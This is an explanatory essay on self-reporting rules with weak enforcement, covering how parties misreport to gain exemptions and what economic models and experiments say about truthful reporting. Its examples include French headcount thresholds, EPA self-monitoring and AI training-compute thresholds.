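# Self-Reporting Rules with Weak Enforcement and Misreporting to Gain Exemptions

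## How self-reporting rules grant exemptions, and how reports go wrong

A self-reporting rule requires a party to report facts about itself and bases the party's legal treatment on the report. Employers report how many people they employ, factories report what they discharge into rivers, and developers of large AI models report how much computation they used for training. The reported fact is often a number, and the law imposes duties on parties above a threshold, such as 50 employees. Parties below the threshold are exempt from some or all of those duties.

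The employer that gains from an exemption also supplies the facts that decide whether it qualifies. If officials check few reports and little happens to those who file false ones, an employer with 52 staff can report 49 to claim an exemption for firms with fewer than 50. How many employers would do this is an empirical question without an obvious answer, since some people tell the truth even when they don't fear a fine. Some wrong reports also come from confusion about what to count.

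### Why governments rely on self-reports

Regulators usually rely on self-reports because inspections are expensive. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) use of such reports in *EPA Cannot Ensure the Accuracy of Self-Reported Compliance Monitoring Data* (1993). The wastewater programme alone covered about 3,400 major facilities and more than 40,000 minor ones, and the high cost of inspections had led the EPA to rely heavily on facilities' own reports.

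*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows formally how self-reporting lowers enforcement costs. A party will admit a harmful act if it would pay no more than it expects to pay by staying silent, and the authority then spends nothing on finding the act. The authority must still examine some of the parties that admit nothing. In an exemption regime, those are the parties that claim to be exempt, so self-reporting saves the least where parties are most tempted to report falsely.

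Firms also have private information that regulators lack. A firm knows its own payroll, and an AI developer knows how large a model it plans to train months before anyone outside could find out. Self-reports also reach regulators sooner than inspection results do. Wastewater facilities generally reported monthly or quarterly, and GAO noted that this let regulators spot problems early and choose where to inspect. GAO also cited a theory that collecting and reporting data draws senior managers' attention to compliance.

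### Four routes to an exemption

Alder is a hypothetical furniture maker in a country where every firm with 40 or more workers must file a yearly headcount with the labour ministry. A firm with 50 or more workers must also share profits with its staff and set up a works council, an elected body that represents employees to management. Alder has 52 workers, and its owner does not want a works council.

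The owner can falsify the report by writing 49 on the form, knowing that the figure is untrue. This is unlawful under any version of the rule.

Suppose instead that four of the 52 come through a staffing agency, though they have worked at Alder for years. Without them, the count is 48. Leaving them out is reclassification, which uses a definition or counting rule to move the same facts into an exempt category. Whether this is legal depends on the rule's wording. If the rule covers only people with an Alder contract, 48 is correct, although the owner has defeated the rule's purpose. If the rule includes agency workers, 48 is a misreport. France has had a 50-employee rule of this kind. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) describes two official ways to count, so one firm could have correct headcounts on both sides of 50. The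 headcount on the tax return averages the number of employees at the end of each quarter and excludes temporary workers. The headcount that triggered the labour-law duties included temporary workers and converted everyone to full-time equivalents.

Alder could also shrink. If three people retire and the owner does not replace them, the form truthfully shows 49 workers. Real adjustment like this changes the activity being reported, and it is lawful. Whether it defeats the rule's purpose depends on what that purpose was. A factory that cuts its emissions to get under a pollution threshold has done roughly what the legislature wanted. But if Alder shrinks, three jobs are lost and the remaining 49 workers have no works council.

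The owner can also send nothing. Owners often don't file because they have judged that the rule does not apply to them. That would be correct for a workshop of 35 people, but the rule does apply to Alder, so not filing is unlawful. The ministry then has no form to question. The owner may have made an honest mistake. Askenazy and colleagues found signs that some French managers or employees believed the duties began at 51 employees, when they began at 50.

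"Misreporting" covers all falsification, and any reclassification or non-filing that the rule does not allow. It excludes real adjustment, though the two can be hard to tell apart in practice. If Alder moves four of its own employees onto an agency's books in December and they keep the same benches and foreman, one could call that either a real change in employment or a change of label.

Misreported firm sizes can make it look as if firms have limited their growth. French tax data show far more firms with 49 employees than with 50, but the spike at 49 disappeared when Askenazy and colleagues recalculated firm size from payroll records. This suggests that firms misstated their size and kept hiring. Several economists had instead concluded from the tax data that firms stopped growing to avoid the duties, and one estimate based on that interpretation put the cost of the rules at 3.4% of GDP.

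The difference also affects which remedies work. An audit of Alder's books would expose a false report of 49. It would do nothing about a lawful report of 48, which only a better definition can fix, or about three unfilled jobs. An auditor who selects firms from the filed returns will also never reach a firm that didn't file one.

### What makes enforcement weak

Enforcement is weak or strong by degree, along three lines: the chance that someone detects a false report, the size of the penalty, and the willingness of the authority to impose it. For a reporter who cares only about money, the three multiply. Say the works council and profit-sharing would cost Alder €30,000 a year. The ministry inspects one firm in 50, the fine for a false headcount is €200,000, and officials impose it on half of the firms they catch. The expected penalty is then

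0.02 × 0.5 × €200,000 = €2,000,

and the false report pays. Coercive enforcement, meaning detection likely enough and penalties large enough to make a false report a bad bet, would require the product to exceed €30,000. The ministry could get there by inspecting more than 30% of firms. It could also raise the fine above €3 million, which a 52-person furniture maker probably could not pay. Kaplow and Shavell build this limit into their model by capping the sanction at a level that one can read as the offender's wealth. They have no separate term for willingness, since in their model everyone whom an examination finds guilty pays. Actual regulators hesitate, settle and run out of staff, so a statute with a frightening maximum fine can still be a weak one.

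Enforcement of the French headcount was weak in all three respects, according to Askenazy and colleagues. The figure on the tax return had no direct effect on a firm's tax bill, so tax inspectors did not concentrate on it, and labour inspectors and social security collectors used other definitions. A wrong figure carried no tax penalty. Firms also had to file their accounts with the commercial courts, which could impose a range of sanctions on those that did not, but rarely did so. Errors in payroll declarations, by contrast, exposed a firm to heavy fines, some of them charged per wrong or missing line. The same employers filed both reports, but only the weakly enforced one showed a spike at 49. This suggests that the fines deterred misreporting, though they may not explain the whole difference. A payroll declaration also lists each employee separately, with dates and hours, which makes it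 harder to leave people out than to understate a total.

Detection can be poor even where an agency has inspectors in the field. GAO found in its survey of the wastewater programme that basic inspections in 21 of 33 responding states did not routinely include a review of how facilities took their samples. It concluded that neither of the two programmes it studied, wastewater and hazardous waste, required inspections routine enough to deter fraud or complete enough to detect it. GAO's later review, *Clean Water Act*, called for the EPA to test state-reported data by random sampling. In November 2023 EPA officials still did not agree that this was necessary, while GAO maintained that the agency could not otherwise ensure the data were accurate.

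A person who files a false report risks legal penalties and a damaged reputation, may feel guilty, and has to keep two sets of records. Together, these burdens make up the lying cost. If it is high, a regime with almost no enforcement may still collect mostly true reports.

### Registration capture

Some reports determine whether the authority knows that there is a party to regulate. In registration capture, those who should be registered decide in practice who must register and under what category. The phrase is modelled on "regulatory capture" and has no settled meaning in the literature. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain that writers have equated regulatory capture with corruption, with influence and with regulatory failure in general. They propose a narrower definition, under which regulation is captured when it is "consistently or repeatedly directed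 away from the public interest" and toward the regulated industry's interests, through the industry's own intent and action.

Registration capture drops the requirement of intent. It occurs when an authority has no list of its own and accepts the one that registrants create. Nobody has to lobby or bribe an official, and the official may be entirely loyal to the public. Because the definition is looser, calling a register captured doesn't assign blame. Firms may have hidden, or the legislature may never have paid for anyone to look for them.

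American wastewater regulation in the early 1990s relied largely on dischargers to identify themselves by applying for permits. EPA officials generally believed that they already knew of all the large dischargers, and that any unknown small ones probably did little harm. About two-thirds of the states that ran the programme had never looked for dischargers without permits. Thirteen states had, and GAO reported that they found more than 200 minor ones, including one that was releasing toxic paint sludge and solvents. That is a small number compared with the more than 40,000 registered minor facilities, but it is a minimum, since most states had not looked.

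In fiscal year 1992, the EPA and the states searched for facilities that had never notified them under the hazardous waste programme, which led to more than 45 civil enforcement actions and over $20 million in penalties. The EPA's enforcement office also argued for such searches because dischargers that stay unregistered avoid the cost of pollution control, which puts those that come forward at a disadvantage.

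### Training compute as a reported number

In AI regulation, a developer's category often depends on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single operation such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled.

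An Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training, can perform 312 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. In a week at that speed, it completes about 1.9×10^20 FLOP (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). One chip would need about ten thousand years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so developers use many thousands at once.

Lawmakers care about training compute because it roughly indicates what a model can do. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors fall predictably as training compute rises, a pattern known as a scaling law, and models with fewer errors tend to be more capable. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, and large amounts cost so much that a threshold spares small companies and universities. But by one estimate in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, better algorithms contribute as much as doubling the compute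 budget every nine months, so a fixed threshold exempts increasingly capable models over time. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute as a first filter to identify models that regulators should examine more closely.

The EU's AI Act sets such a threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how a developer may work out its own figure. One method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For some large language models of the "dense" type, which use all their parameters on every piece of text, the European Commission (2025) gives a shortcut:

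training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numerical values that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or fragments of words in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations.

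For a model with 3×10^11 parameters (300 billion) and 5×10^13 training tokens (50 trillion), the formula gives

6 × (3×10^11) × (5×10^13) = 9×10^25 FLOP,

which is 10% below a threshold of 10^26. Another 6 trillion tokens would carry the model over the line.

This developer could take any of the four routes. It may have made a real adjustment, stopping at 50 trillion tokens to stay below the threshold. It may have used 60 trillion, for a true total of 1.08×10^26, and reported 50 trillion. It may have left out of its report a later stage of training that would have put the total above 10^26. Whether that is allowed depends on what the law counts, which is still disputed. In all three cases the form shows 9×10^25. The developer may also decide that the rule does not apply to it and send no form.

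Even an honest report can be inaccurate. The European Commission accepts any estimation method that the provider judges accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If a 10^26 rule allowed the same margin, a report of 9×10^25 would be acceptable for a true value anywhere from 6.3×10^25 to 1.17×10^26. Companies may not track exactly how much compute they use, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), and a developer could claim that it had spread its compute across several models or wasted much of it. Regulators cannot easily check such claims from outside. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the approaches of the EU, the US and the UK, including a since-revoked US order, and found that none had established an independent technical way to verify reported compute.

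## What formal models say about truthful reporting

A party that falls under a rule can report truthfully and carry the cost of the duties, or misreport and save that cost. Call the saving B, the value of the exemption. A misreporting party pays a penalty F with probability p, the chance that the authority both detects the false report and punishes it. It also bears the lying cost c, whether or not anyone finds out. On average, misreporting leaves it better off by B − pF − c, so a party that cares only about this sum misreports when

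B > pF + c.

Suppose an exemption would save an AI developer $20 million, an invented figure. If the law caps the penalty at $1 million, a developer whose lying cost is below $19 million will misreport even when detection is certain, so hiring more inspectors would not help. If the penalty is $300 million and the developer has no lying cost, the expected penalty reaches $20 million once the authority catches and punishes about one false report in 15 (p = 20/300, or about 6.7%).

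This arithmetic assumes that the developer keeps the $20 million even if the authority catches it. If the authority can also take back the saving, the developer keeps B only with probability 1 − p, and it misreports when (1 − p)B > pF + c. With no lying cost, the $300 million penalty now deters misreporting once p reaches 20/320, or 6.25%, which is barely lower than before. The $1 million penalty now deters it too, but only once p reaches 20/21, or about 95%. Sometimes the authority has nothing to take back, as when a developer skipped a safety test before releasing a model and can no longer run it before release.

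Heyes (1998), reviewing the enforcement of environmental rules, starts from a similar condition, that a firm complies only if compliance costs it no more than the expected penalty. Firms differ in these costs, so the same inspections and fines lead some firms to comply but not others. In an exemption regime, the parties with the most reason to misreport are those that would find the duties most expensive, and they may well be the parties the legislature had in mind when it wrote the duties.

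### Why people confess

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, confessions save enforcement money without increasing violations. Suppose an authority examines 20% of the factories that report no chemical spill and fines each one it catches hiding a spill $500,000. A factory that hides a spill expects to pay $100,000. If the authority charges $100,000 for a confessed spill, the factory has no reason to hide it, and a slightly lower charge would give it a reason to confess. Spilling costs a factory as much on average as before, so no more factories spill, but the authority has fewer factories to examine. If 300 of 1,000 factories have spills and all confess, the authority examines 20% of the other 700, or 140 factories instead of 200.

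Malik showed in 1993 that self-reporting lowers the cost of achieving a given level of compliance, as Rablen and Samuel (2021) recount in *Self-reporting and Market Structure*. Rablen and Samuel modelled markets with a limited number of firms and a regulator that weighs harm against the costs of preventing it. When the market is concentrated and an audit costs the same regardless of firm size, the regulator does best by auditing less under self-reporting and accepting lower compliance, even though self-reporting makes enforcement cheaper.

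Factories confess because the authority might examine them if they stay silent. If it stopped examining silent factories, they would face no penalty for staying silent and would confess only if confessing carried no penalty either. Kaplow and Shavell also extend the model to several harmful acts of differing severity, where each party must report which act it committed, if any. In the cheapest scheme that keeps the reports truthful, the authority examines parties more often the less harm they admit. It imposes the maximum penalty on anyone it catches lying and charges nothing further to those whose reports prove true.

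A regulator can set the charge for a confessed spill to match the expected penalty it can threaten. It has no such freedom with an exemption, because a party that truthfully reports that the rule covers it must then pay for the duties. The party will report truthfully only if the cost of those duties, B, is no greater than the expected penalty for lying, pF, plus the cost of lying, c. If the expected penalty is $1 million and lying costs nothing, the duties must cost the party $1 million or less. A regulator with a weak threat can therefore get honest reports when duties are light, but when they are heavy, a party saves more by falsely claiming the exemption than it expects to lose. The regulator could lighten the duties to keep reports honest, but it would lose whatever protection the heavier duties gave.

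Livernois and McKenna (1996), in *Truth or Consequences?*, found a related effect in a model of pollution standards where firms must report their own compliance. Under plausible conditions, lowering fines for non-compliance raised compliance. A likely reason is that firms admit violations more readily when the fines are lower, and the regulator can then order them to stop.

### Reports that nobody checks

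If p is zero and lying does not itself reduce the developer's payoff, the report is what economists call cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model, in which a sender with private information sends a message to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. Here the sender is a developer that knows whether a rule covers it, and the receiver is a regulator that does not.

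Suppose the rule should cover 10 of 100 developers, and the regulator is more likely to exempt a developer that reports "exempt" than one that reports "covered". All 100 want the exemption, including the 10 that do not qualify. Sending a report is free, so all 100 report "exempt". The regulator can then infer only that each developer has a 10% chance of being one the rule should cover, which it already knew. If the regulator instead treats both reports alike, developers may send either one, and the reports again make no difference.

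The reports therefore carry no useful information in any equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing only its own behaviour. Wolitzky (2024), in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, gives this as a standard case, in which the sender always wants the receiver to choose the same one of two actions. A regulator free to decide will ignore the reports and treat all 100 developers the same, while one that must by law accept the reports will exempt all 100.

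Cheap talk can convey some information when the two sides' interests partly coincide. Suppose a plant's safety is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The regulator wants to give the owner a degree of freedom equal to the plant's safety, and the owner wants 0.1 more than that. The owner cannot credibly report an exact figure, because it would overstate safety by 0.1 if the regulator believed it. But it can credibly report whether safety is above or below 0.3. The regulator then grants freedom equal to the midpoint of the reported range, 0.65 or 0.15. An owner whose plant has a safety of 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints, so owners below 0.3 prefer the low report and owners above 0.3 prefer the high one. If the owner wanted 0.25 more than the regulator, even this coarse report would not be credible.

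Crawford and Sobel proved that under their assumptions every equilibrium has this form, in which the sender reveals only a range. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (2021) corrected errors in part of the proof, but the theorem stood. An all-or-nothing exemption leaves no shared interest of this kind, because parties of every size want the same decision.

Another exception applies to senders with several facts to report. In an example from Wolitzky, a seller who profits equally from selling either of two goods can credibly tell a buyer which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a firm with two plants might truthfully report which is more dangerous if the regulator will inspect exactly one of them and the firm does not mind which. But Wolitzky points out that if the sender even slightly prefers one outcome, the message seems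 likely to reflect that preference instead of the truth.

### Evidence and the cost of lying

A regulator can learn more if parties hold evidence they cannot forge. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, credits Grossman and Milgrom with starting this line of work in 1981. In their models, a party can withhold information but cannot lie about it, so withholding counts against that party.

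Suppose five developers used 2, 4, 6, 8 and 12 units of training compute, and each pays a supervision fee in proportion to the regulator's estimate of its compute. Each has a tamper-proof log that it may show or withhold. If all five stay silent, the regulator assumes the average of 6.4 for each. The developers at 2, 4 and 6 can lower their fees by showing their logs. The average of the remaining two is then 10, so the developer at 8 shows its log too. Only the largest developer is still silent, and the regulator now knows that it used 12 units. Economists call this process unravelling. For an exemption, unravelling amounts to presuming that the rule covers every party that does not prove it is exempt.

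Besides authentic documents, unravelling requires that every party have the evidence and be able to show it easily. Otherwise, the regulator will mistake honest parties without records for large ones. The evidence must also be complete, since a developer could show a genuine log of one training run and leave out a second. Finally, the regulator must know which parties are silent. It can't infer anything from the silence of a developer it has never heard of, so unravelling doesn't begin under registration capture.

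Kartik's own model allows lying, but lying reduces the sender's utility, and each further step away from the truth reduces it by more than the one before. The sender wants the receiver to believe that its type is higher than it is. In the equilibria Kartik studies, almost every sender exaggerates. The receiver expects this and discounts the claims, so the exaggeration does not fool it on average. The receiver would discount a truthful claim too, so even senders who would rather be honest have to exaggerate. Senders with low types exaggerate by different amounts, which lets the receiver work out their true types. Those near the top run out of room to exaggerate and send the same highest messages, so the receiver cannot tell them apart. This happens however large the loss from lying is, although a larger loss brings reports closer to the truth.

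A regulator applying a fixed legal threshold cannot discount claims in this way. If the law exempts firms with fewer than 50 workers, a firm that reports 49 gets the exemption even if everyone suspects it has 52. A works council and profit-sharing would cost Alder, the furniture maker, €30,000 a year. Suppose lying costs a firm €500 times the square of the number of workers it hides. Alder could hide three workers for €4,500, and a firm of 56 could hide seven for €24,500. A firm of 57 would have to hide eight, which at €32,000 would cost more than complying. Firms with 50 to 56 workers would therefore all report 49, while larger firms would report honestly. So even when lying is costly, reports from firms just above the threshold can be unreliable.

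Kartik also counts penalties after random audits as a lying cost, whereas in the condition B > pF + c they are part of pF. Experimenters have directly measured people's dislike of lying. The theory requires only that lying have a cost and that bigger lies have a higher one.

### Checks without fines

Occasional checks can keep reports honest even if a liar loses only the benefit it was claiming. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) models a principal with one item to give away, such as a government choosing a town for a new hospital. Every town wants the hospital, and only the town itself knows how much its residents would use it. The government can pay for a study that reveals the truth about any town, but it cannot charge or fine anyone.

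In the best procedure, the government names a favoured town and a threshold in advance. Suppose it favours Ashby over Birch and Cedar. If Birch and Cedar both report values below the threshold (after subtracting the cost of a study), Ashby gets the hospital without a study. If either reports a value above the threshold, the government studies the town with the highest report, which may be Ashby, and gives it the hospital if the report is true. Birch and Cedar can win only by passing a study, so they gain nothing by exaggerating. Ashby wins without a study only when the others report low values, and then its own report makes no difference. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that every optimal procedure amounts to one of this kind or a random choice among several.

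Under this procedure, the government needs to check at most one town because there is only one hospital. Exemptions are usually open to everyone who qualifies, so one party's claim does not crowd out another's, and checking only the strongest claim would leave every other party free to lie. A legislature could create competition by issuing a fixed number of waivers, but it would then have to refuse some parties that deserved one.

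Other models relax these assumptions, but their best rules are less accurate. *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (2024) studies several identical items and a fixed number of checks. Its best rule gives items to the parties with the highest values, then distributes others by lottery. In *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017) let the principal check the winner afterwards but impose only a limited penalty for a false claim. With many competitors, the best rule shortlists everyone above a threshold and a fraction of those below it, then picks a winner from the shortlist at random. Parties with weak cases have less reason to lie if they have some chance of winning honestly.

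Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, calculate how much checking it takes to get truthful reports when parties do not compete. Their main example is a take-home exam that students mark themselves. The teacher can have some students retake it under supervision, and wants every student to get the grade they deserve while retesting as few as possible. Meir and colleagues require that telling the truth be each student's best choice whatever the others do, and that no honest student ever get less than they deserve. They also limit the penalty.

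Their solution gives everyone a minimum, γ, without a check. Anyone may claim a larger amount t, and the authority checks that claim with probability q. If it does not check, the claimant receives t. If it finds a lie, the claimant loses the benefit and pays a penalty ξ as well. A liar therefore expects to receive

(1 − q)t − qξ.

To make lying no better than accepting the minimum, the authority sets this equal to γ, which gives

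q = (t − γ)/(t + ξ).

In the earlier example, an exemption is worth $20 million to the developer. With no guaranteed minimum and a penalty of $300 million, the authority must check 20/320 of exemption claims, or 6.25%, the same figure as before. If a liar loses only the exemption, ξ is zero and the authority must check every claim. Giving every developer $10 million of relief from the duties, whether or not it qualifies for the exemption, would halve the required rate to (20 − 10)/20, or 50%.

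Meir and colleagues' main theorem is that no scheme meeting their requirements can beat this family of schemes on both accuracy and the number of checks. A corollary is that if a caught liar loses only the benefit and some parties truly deserve nothing, the authority must either check everyone or overpay some of them.

They also apply the formula to the distribution of US incomes across tax brackets in 2013. Auditing 30% of people would keep tax reports truthful with no overpayment. The example assumes that the government would tax away the entire income of anyone it caught cheating, with no separate fine. Capping the top tax rate at 25% would lower the audit rate to 14.6%, and taxpayers would keep an extra 0.3% of their income on average.

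These results assume that the authority knows who has filed a claim and that a check reveals the exact truth. If checks are noisy, a penalty for any mismatch will sometimes fall on an honest party. This would happen with training compute if an auditor could only estimate the true figure. Meir and colleagues instead base a checked party's payment on the measured result, so that an honest claim earns the most on average. In one version, the authority checks a claim of t with probability t, on a scale from 0 to 1. It pays 1/4 + t to a party it does not check and 2s − 3/4 to one it does, where s is the measured value. A party whose true value is v then expects 1/4 + 2vt − t², which is highest when t = v. This requires more checking, some overpayment and the power to impose a loss of up to 3/4. Meir and colleagues conjecture that if the authority cannot take away more than the benefit, no scheme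 does better than some mix of checking everyone and paying everyone in full.

An authority that knew the exact number of parties of each type could do much better, even with noisy checks. Suppose it knew that exactly 10 of 100 developers were covered, but not which ones. If 93 claimed to be exempt, at least three must be lying, and it could check all 93. In Meir and colleagues' version, this threat produces one equilibrium, in which everyone reports truthfully and the authority checks no one. They think an authority is unlikely to have such exact information.

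### Past violators and second reporters

In the models so far, a false report brings at most one punishment. A regulator that keeps track of past violations can also use the prospect of future inspections to deter violations. Harrington showed in 1988 that this can lead firms to comply even when the expected fine is lower than the cost of compliance. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) gives an example in which the regulator divides firms into two groups. It inspects 20% of the firms in group 1 each period and fines violators 50. In group 2, it inspects 50% and fines violators 300. Firms caught violating in group 1 move to group 2. A firm that passes an inspection in group 2 has a 90% chance of moving back to group 1.

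Suppose compliance costs 200 per period. A firm in group 2 expects a fine of 0.5 × 300 = 150 if it violates, so violating saves it 50 this period. But complying gives it a 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% chance of returning to group 1, where the expected fine for violating is only 10. With Cason and Gangadharan's discount factor of 0.9, a firm that starts in group 2 and always violates faces an expected total cost of 1,500. Complying in group 2 and violating in group 1 costs about 877, so the firm complies when it is in group 2. If the chance of moving back after an inspection falls from 90% to 10%, that policy costs about 1,737, which is more than 1,500, so the firm violates in both groups.

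Harrington's scheme uses a weak threat to get some compliance, but far from full compliance. The firm cheats in group 1 and complies in group 2. In each period, it has a 20% chance of moving from group 1 to group 2, or a 45% chance of moving back if it is already in group 2, so it complies about 31% of the time in the long run. When Cason and Gangadharan tested this version on students, 63% of choices in group 2 were to comply, against 11% in group 1. The difference was in the predicted direction, but smaller than the predicted 100% against 0%.

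Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, found that Harrington's result depends heavily on assuming that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. *Regulatory dealing* offers a different explanation for why firms comply under weak threats, which is that the agency tolerates violations in some areas in return for better compliance in others. Both explanations require the agency to deal with the same firm repeatedly and detect at least some of its violations. A developer that expects to file only one or two reports has little to fear from closer inspection later.

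A regulator can also ask someone else for the same fact. Wolitzky describes a receiver who hears from two informed senders and can take an action that both dislike more than anything else the receiver might reasonably do. The receiver believes the reports if they agree and takes the disliked action if they don't. A sender that expects the other to be honest then does best to be honest too. Suppose a firm and its payroll bank both report the firm's headcount, and any mismatch brings a costly audit of both. The firm gains nothing by reporting 49 if it expects the bank to report 52.

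Checking one party's report against another's works only if both parties know the fact, the regulator has a response that hurts them both, and they don't agree on the same lie. A cloud provider that rents chips to a developer could supply a second figure for training compute, but it earns money from that developer.

Later events can sometimes check a report in place of a second reporter. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) models banks that flag suspected money laundering and earn credit when the suspicion proves correct. A bank benefits from reporting truthfully if the credit outweighs the extra cost of investigations and of revealing information to competitors. This result depends on audits, subpoenas or defaults that reveal the truth and occur regardless of what any one bank reports. If investigators examined only the transactions that banks flagged, a bank could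 hide illegal transfers by not flagging them.

### Licences for AI systems

A regulator may have to judge an AI system by its outputs alone. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask when such a regulator could keep every non-compliant provider out of a market without driving out compliant ones. Each provider knows how its system behaves, but the regulator sees only results on a limited sample of test cases, so a non-compliant system may pass by luck.

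Their solution is to make providers bet on their own systems. A provider pays an entry fee and chooses a licence from a menu. Each licence ties the maximum price the provider may charge to its system's test results. The regulator designs the menu so that a non-compliant provider cannot expect to earn back its fee under any licence, while each compliant provider can expect a profit under at least one. A profit-seeking provider therefore stays out if it knows its system breaks the rule. Its decision to pay the fee or stay out shows whether it believes its system complies, so the regulator doesn't have to ask.

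Singh and colleagues, who represent each system by the probabilities of its possible test results, prove that such a menu exists only for rules under which the set of non-compliant systems is convex and closed. Convexity means that any random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant, and closedness is a technical condition on the set's boundary.

Suppose a rule requires a diagnostic system to be at least 65% accurate for each of two groups of patients. One model is 90% accurate for the first group and 50% for the second, and another has the reverse scores. Both break the rule. A provider that sends each case to one of the two models at random scores 70% for both groups and passes, without improving either model. If the regulator bans such mixtures, it must also refuse an honest provider whose single model scores 70% for both groups, because the test results look the same.

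Many regulatory checklists have this weakness, because they count a system as non-compliant if it fails any one of several tests. Singh and colleagues suggest that regulators could use a weighted average of the groups' scores instead. If two systems each fall short on this average, a mix of them does too. But a high score for one group can then make up for a poor score for the other.

A test of the licences used a bird-classification task in which most training photographs of waterbirds had water in the background. A model that relied on the background counted as non-compliant. The entry fee was 15, and a licence could earn at most 250. As test results accumulated, the compliant model's licence rose to 250, while the non-compliant model's licence never earned back the fee.

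The licences require tests that reflect how the deployed system behaves. They also require the regulator to make the provider's income depend on the results, which it cannot do if the provider enters the market without registering. Singh and colleagues consider rules about a model's internal properties unenforceable in their setting, because the regulator cannot observe those properties. An exact training-compute figure would be just as hard to enforce, since two systems could give the same test results after very different amounts of training. Their theorem might help a regulator replace a compute threshold with a rule about behaviour, but it gives no way to check a compute figure.

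### Numbers that the models leave open

A model shows what follows from given values of p, B and c, but those values have to come from elsewhere. Simulations have the same limit. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates firms that learn to operate at the edge of rules written for computers to apply. Rules that adapted to counter gaming reduced the share of conduct at the boundary by 0.032, with a p-value below 0.001. The p-value reflects variation between runs of the simulation and, as the paper acknowledges, does not measure uncertainty about real firms.

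The chance of detection is hard to estimate because undetected false reports leave no record. Heyes notes that an official compliance rate of 70% means only that inspectors have not established a violation at 70% of firms. The true rate may be much lower. Outsiders often can't observe the exemption's value either. A developer knows what the duties would cost it, but it has reason to exaggerate that cost when it lobbies against the rule and to understate it when an investigator asks about its motives.

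Honest reporting under a weak threat can have several explanations. If a developer with an apparent $20 million at stake reports truthfully under an expected penalty of $1 million, its lying cost may be at least $19 million. But the exemption may also be worth far less than outsiders think, the developer may overestimate its chance of being caught, or it may expect closer inspections in later years, as in Harrington's model. Each explanation fits the same report, but they imply different responses if the duties became twice as expensive or if the developer learned how rarely anyone checks.

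## Experiments on honesty, audits and penalties

Experiments can help show why people report honestly, because the experimenter decides who faces a check. In a laboratory, the experimenter can make detection impossible, so any remaining honesty must have a cause other than fear of being caught. In the field, a regulator can inspect randomly chosen firms or taxpayers and compare their behaviour with everyone else's.

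### Die rolls that nobody else sees

In the simplest experiments, a person rolls a die in private and is paid according to the number they report. In the original version, Fischbacher and Heusi (2008) paid 1 to 5 Swiss francs for reports of 1 to 5, and nothing for a 6. The experimenter could not see the roll, so nobody risked being caught. But a fair die lands on each number a sixth of the time, so a departure from that pattern in a large group's reports shows how much the group lied.

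Few people would lie to earn nothing, so almost everyone who reports a 6 has probably rolled one. An honest person rolls a 6 one time in six, so multiplying the share of reported sixes by six gives a rough estimate of the share of honest people. The published version of the study, *Lies in disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2013), put that share at 39%, which by this method corresponds to about 6.5% of subjects reporting a 6. About 20% of subjects lied as much as they could. Many others lied only partially, for example by reporting a 4 after rolling a 1.

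Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 subjects in 47 countries. To compare results from dice, coins and urns, they scored every report from −1 for the lowest-paying to 1 for the highest-paying, so that an honest group would average 0. The actual average was 0.234, which means subjects took about a quarter of the possible gain from lying. If the best report paid $1 and the worst paid nothing, subjects would earn about 62 cents on average, compared with 50 cents if they were all honest.

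The experiment closest to an exemption claim is a coin flip in which subjects are paid for reporting one of the two sides. At a score of 0.234, about 62 subjects in 100 would claim the winning side, although only 50 would have flipped it. If nobody lies to their own disadvantage, about a quarter of the losers (12 of 50) lied. In the cheap-talk model, by contrast, every party that gains from a free and uncheckable lie tells it.

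This pattern barely changed across settings. Abeler and colleagues show that the average score did not rise much above 0.5 in any country. Subjects did not lie more when they repeated the task, and fewer than one in 20 of those who reported many coin flips claimed the winning side every time. Just over half of the subjects were students, but the others included bankers, children and nuns. Several studies found that people who cheat in these tasks also tend to cheat outside the laboratory.

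Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments on more than 1,600 people to find out why people held back from lying. In one, subjects drew from an urn with two possible outcomes, one of which paid more. When the share of high-paying draws rose from 10% to 60%, the share of subjects who falsely reported the better outcome rose by almost 30 percentage points. A claim to have drawn the better outcome looks less suspicious when six people in ten draw it than when only one in ten does. In another experiment, subjects made the draw on a computer, so the experimenters could recover the true result. Subjects exaggerated significantly less, even though a double-blind procedure was meant to reassure them that a lie would have no material consequences. Changing what subjects believed about other people's reports made no difference.

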